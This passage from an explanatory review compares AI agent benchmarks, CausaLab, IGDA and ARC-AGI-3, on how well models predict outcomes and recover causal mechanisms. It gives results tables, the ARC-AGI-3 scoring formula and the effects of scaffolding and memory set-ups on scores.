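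4. It also reports a causal graph and an equation for the frequency.

These experiments are soft interventions, like those of Yan and Tajer, because changing a property shifts only its base value.

CausaLab scores the prediction and the mechanism separately. The main score for the graph, F1, combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the agent reported. A perfect graph scores 1. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting, GPT-5-mini, and the open-weight model Qwen3.5 with and without extended reasoning, on about 50 graphs of each size. The table gives the share of correct predictions, then the graph score:

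| Variables | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5, reasoning | Qwen3.5, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100%, 1.00 | 90%, 0.89 | 96%, 0.80 | 72%, 0.76 |
| 4 | 94%, 0.96 | 48%, 0.79 | 52%, 0.60 | 52%, 0.54 |
| 5 | 92%, 0.91 | 18%, 0.70 | 36%, 0.58 | 22%, 0.57 |
| 6 | 80%, 0.84 | 24%, 0.63 | 34%, 0.48 | 20%, 0.43 |
| 7 | 64%, 0.75 | 16%, 0.52 | 36%, 0.39 | 22%, 0.33 |

Success at the task is only loosely related to recovering the mechanism. Scores on both tend to fall as the system grows, and GPT-5.2 does best on both. But with seven variables, Qwen3.5 with reasoning predicted more than twice as many frequencies correctly as GPT-5-mini, even though its graphs were less accurate.

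The two scores differ more when the agent gets different kinds of evidence. For GPT-5.2 with six variables:

| Evidence | Correct predictions | Graph score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 records, no experiments | 92% | 0.47 |
| 5 records and up to 20 experiments | 80% | 0.80 |
| Up to 20 experiments, no records | 82% | 0.31 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent can predict well without understanding the mechanism. The details suggest a milder reading of the first row. GPT-5.2 reported only about a third of the true arrows there, but every arrow it reported was correct, and it found all the parents of the frequency and their exact weights. Predicting the second crystal's frequency requires nothing more, because the agent can see that crystal's other properties. So GPT-5.2 learned the part of the mechanism that the task rewarded. Leaving out other arrows may also have been reasonable, since observation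 alone often can't identify their direction.

The missing arrows would matter if the agent had to choose which property to change to raise the frequency, because some properties affect it only through others. CausaLab has no such task. It measures a kind of payoff and knowledge of the mechanism, but the payoff depends on only part of the mechanism. It also doesn't measure regret, because the agent can run experiments up to the limit without penalty.

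Like the adults who failed the blicket task, the agents often stopped too early. In tests with four and five variables, GPT-5-mini left about half of its experiments unused, whether it succeeded or failed. When it failed, its final equation often contradicted data it had already collected. Having it check its hypothesis against the data before answering raised its success rate with four variables from 48% to 60%. The gain is only six episodes out of 50 and could be chance, but the check takes very little extra work.

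When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the results of a well-chosen series of experiments instead of letting it choose its own, its prediction success rate with four variables rose to 90%, but its graph score fell from 0.79 to 0.73.

An earlier test, *IGDA* (Havrilla, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi, 2025), measured only how well a pipeline built on Llama-3-70B recovered the causal graph. The pipeline predicted which real variables affect which from their names and descriptions, then selected the least certain arrows for experiments. Each experiment revealed directly whether an arrow exists. On most of the graphs, this worked better than choosing arrows at random. Because the variables had meaningful names, the model could use information from its training. The method still did well on a graph of proteins that was too new for the model to have memorised.

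### How ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests whether an agent can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nobody tells it what these actions do or what the goal is. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones in new ways, so remembering which actions worked before is not enough, as with the new substance in the vaccine problem.

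The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number people take. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, it scores

(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15, so an agent that matches people on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 3/15, or 20%.

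Low scores are therefore hard to interpret. On the official leaderboard, an agent must stop after taking five times as many actions on a level as a human. An agent that completed every level at that pace would score only 4%. The best score at launch was 0.5%, which an agent could get by completing only the first level, at human speed, in about one game in thirteen.

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who failed. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. "Humans can solve 100% of the games" therefore means that some people can solve each one, though a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

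### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. Later scores depend heavily on the set-up. In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how these two changes affected GPT-5.6's scores.

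| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| By December | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100% |

The July score comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The scores through September are for 55 games that the foundation doesn't publish.

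GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the other, so memory limits caused much of the shortfall. This fits the proof by Yamin and colleagues about what a competent agent has to remember.

Zeng and colleagues used a different kind of scaffolding, in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With this scaffolding, GPT-5.6 scored about 95% on the public games, up from 13% without it, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 99%. The public games are easier than the unpublished ones, and the researchers reran low-scoring games and kept the better result. Even so, the improvement is very large for a method that doesn't change the model itself.

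Scaffolding that people design for particular games doesn't always work on others. In one test at launch, a set-up developed on three of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on a different game.

### Payoff and mechanism in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 score measures payoff. Of the tests described here, it comes closest to measuring regret, because every extra action counts against the agent, including actions it takes only to learn. An agent loses points if it experiments too much, or if it experiments too little and then wanders. With the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI agents to need many more actions than people, even in games they solved.

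The benchmark doesn't score knowledge of the mechanism, but GPT-6 Astra's notes are some evidence of it. ARC Prize reports that the model recorded the positions of objects, the rules for how they interact and its planned moves in a compact notation of its own. In a separate set-up where it could run code, it wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding paths, then added others for combat and for moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened. An agent that does this has an explicit model of at least part of the game. Yang and colleagues scored such models for the crystals, but nobody has scored how accurate or complete the models of these games are.

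GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested in CausaLab, is older than GPT-5.4, which scored 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. CausaLab's scores therefore probably understate what the latest models can do, and the blicket results probably do too.

ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out chance variation in outcomes, one of the main difficulties in learning a mechanism. Its games are deterministic, so an agent needs to see what an action does in a given state only once. Among these tests, the clearest evidence on how agents handle chance comes from the blicket machine that worked only 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong in about a quarter of episodes with that machine, with or without scaffolding.
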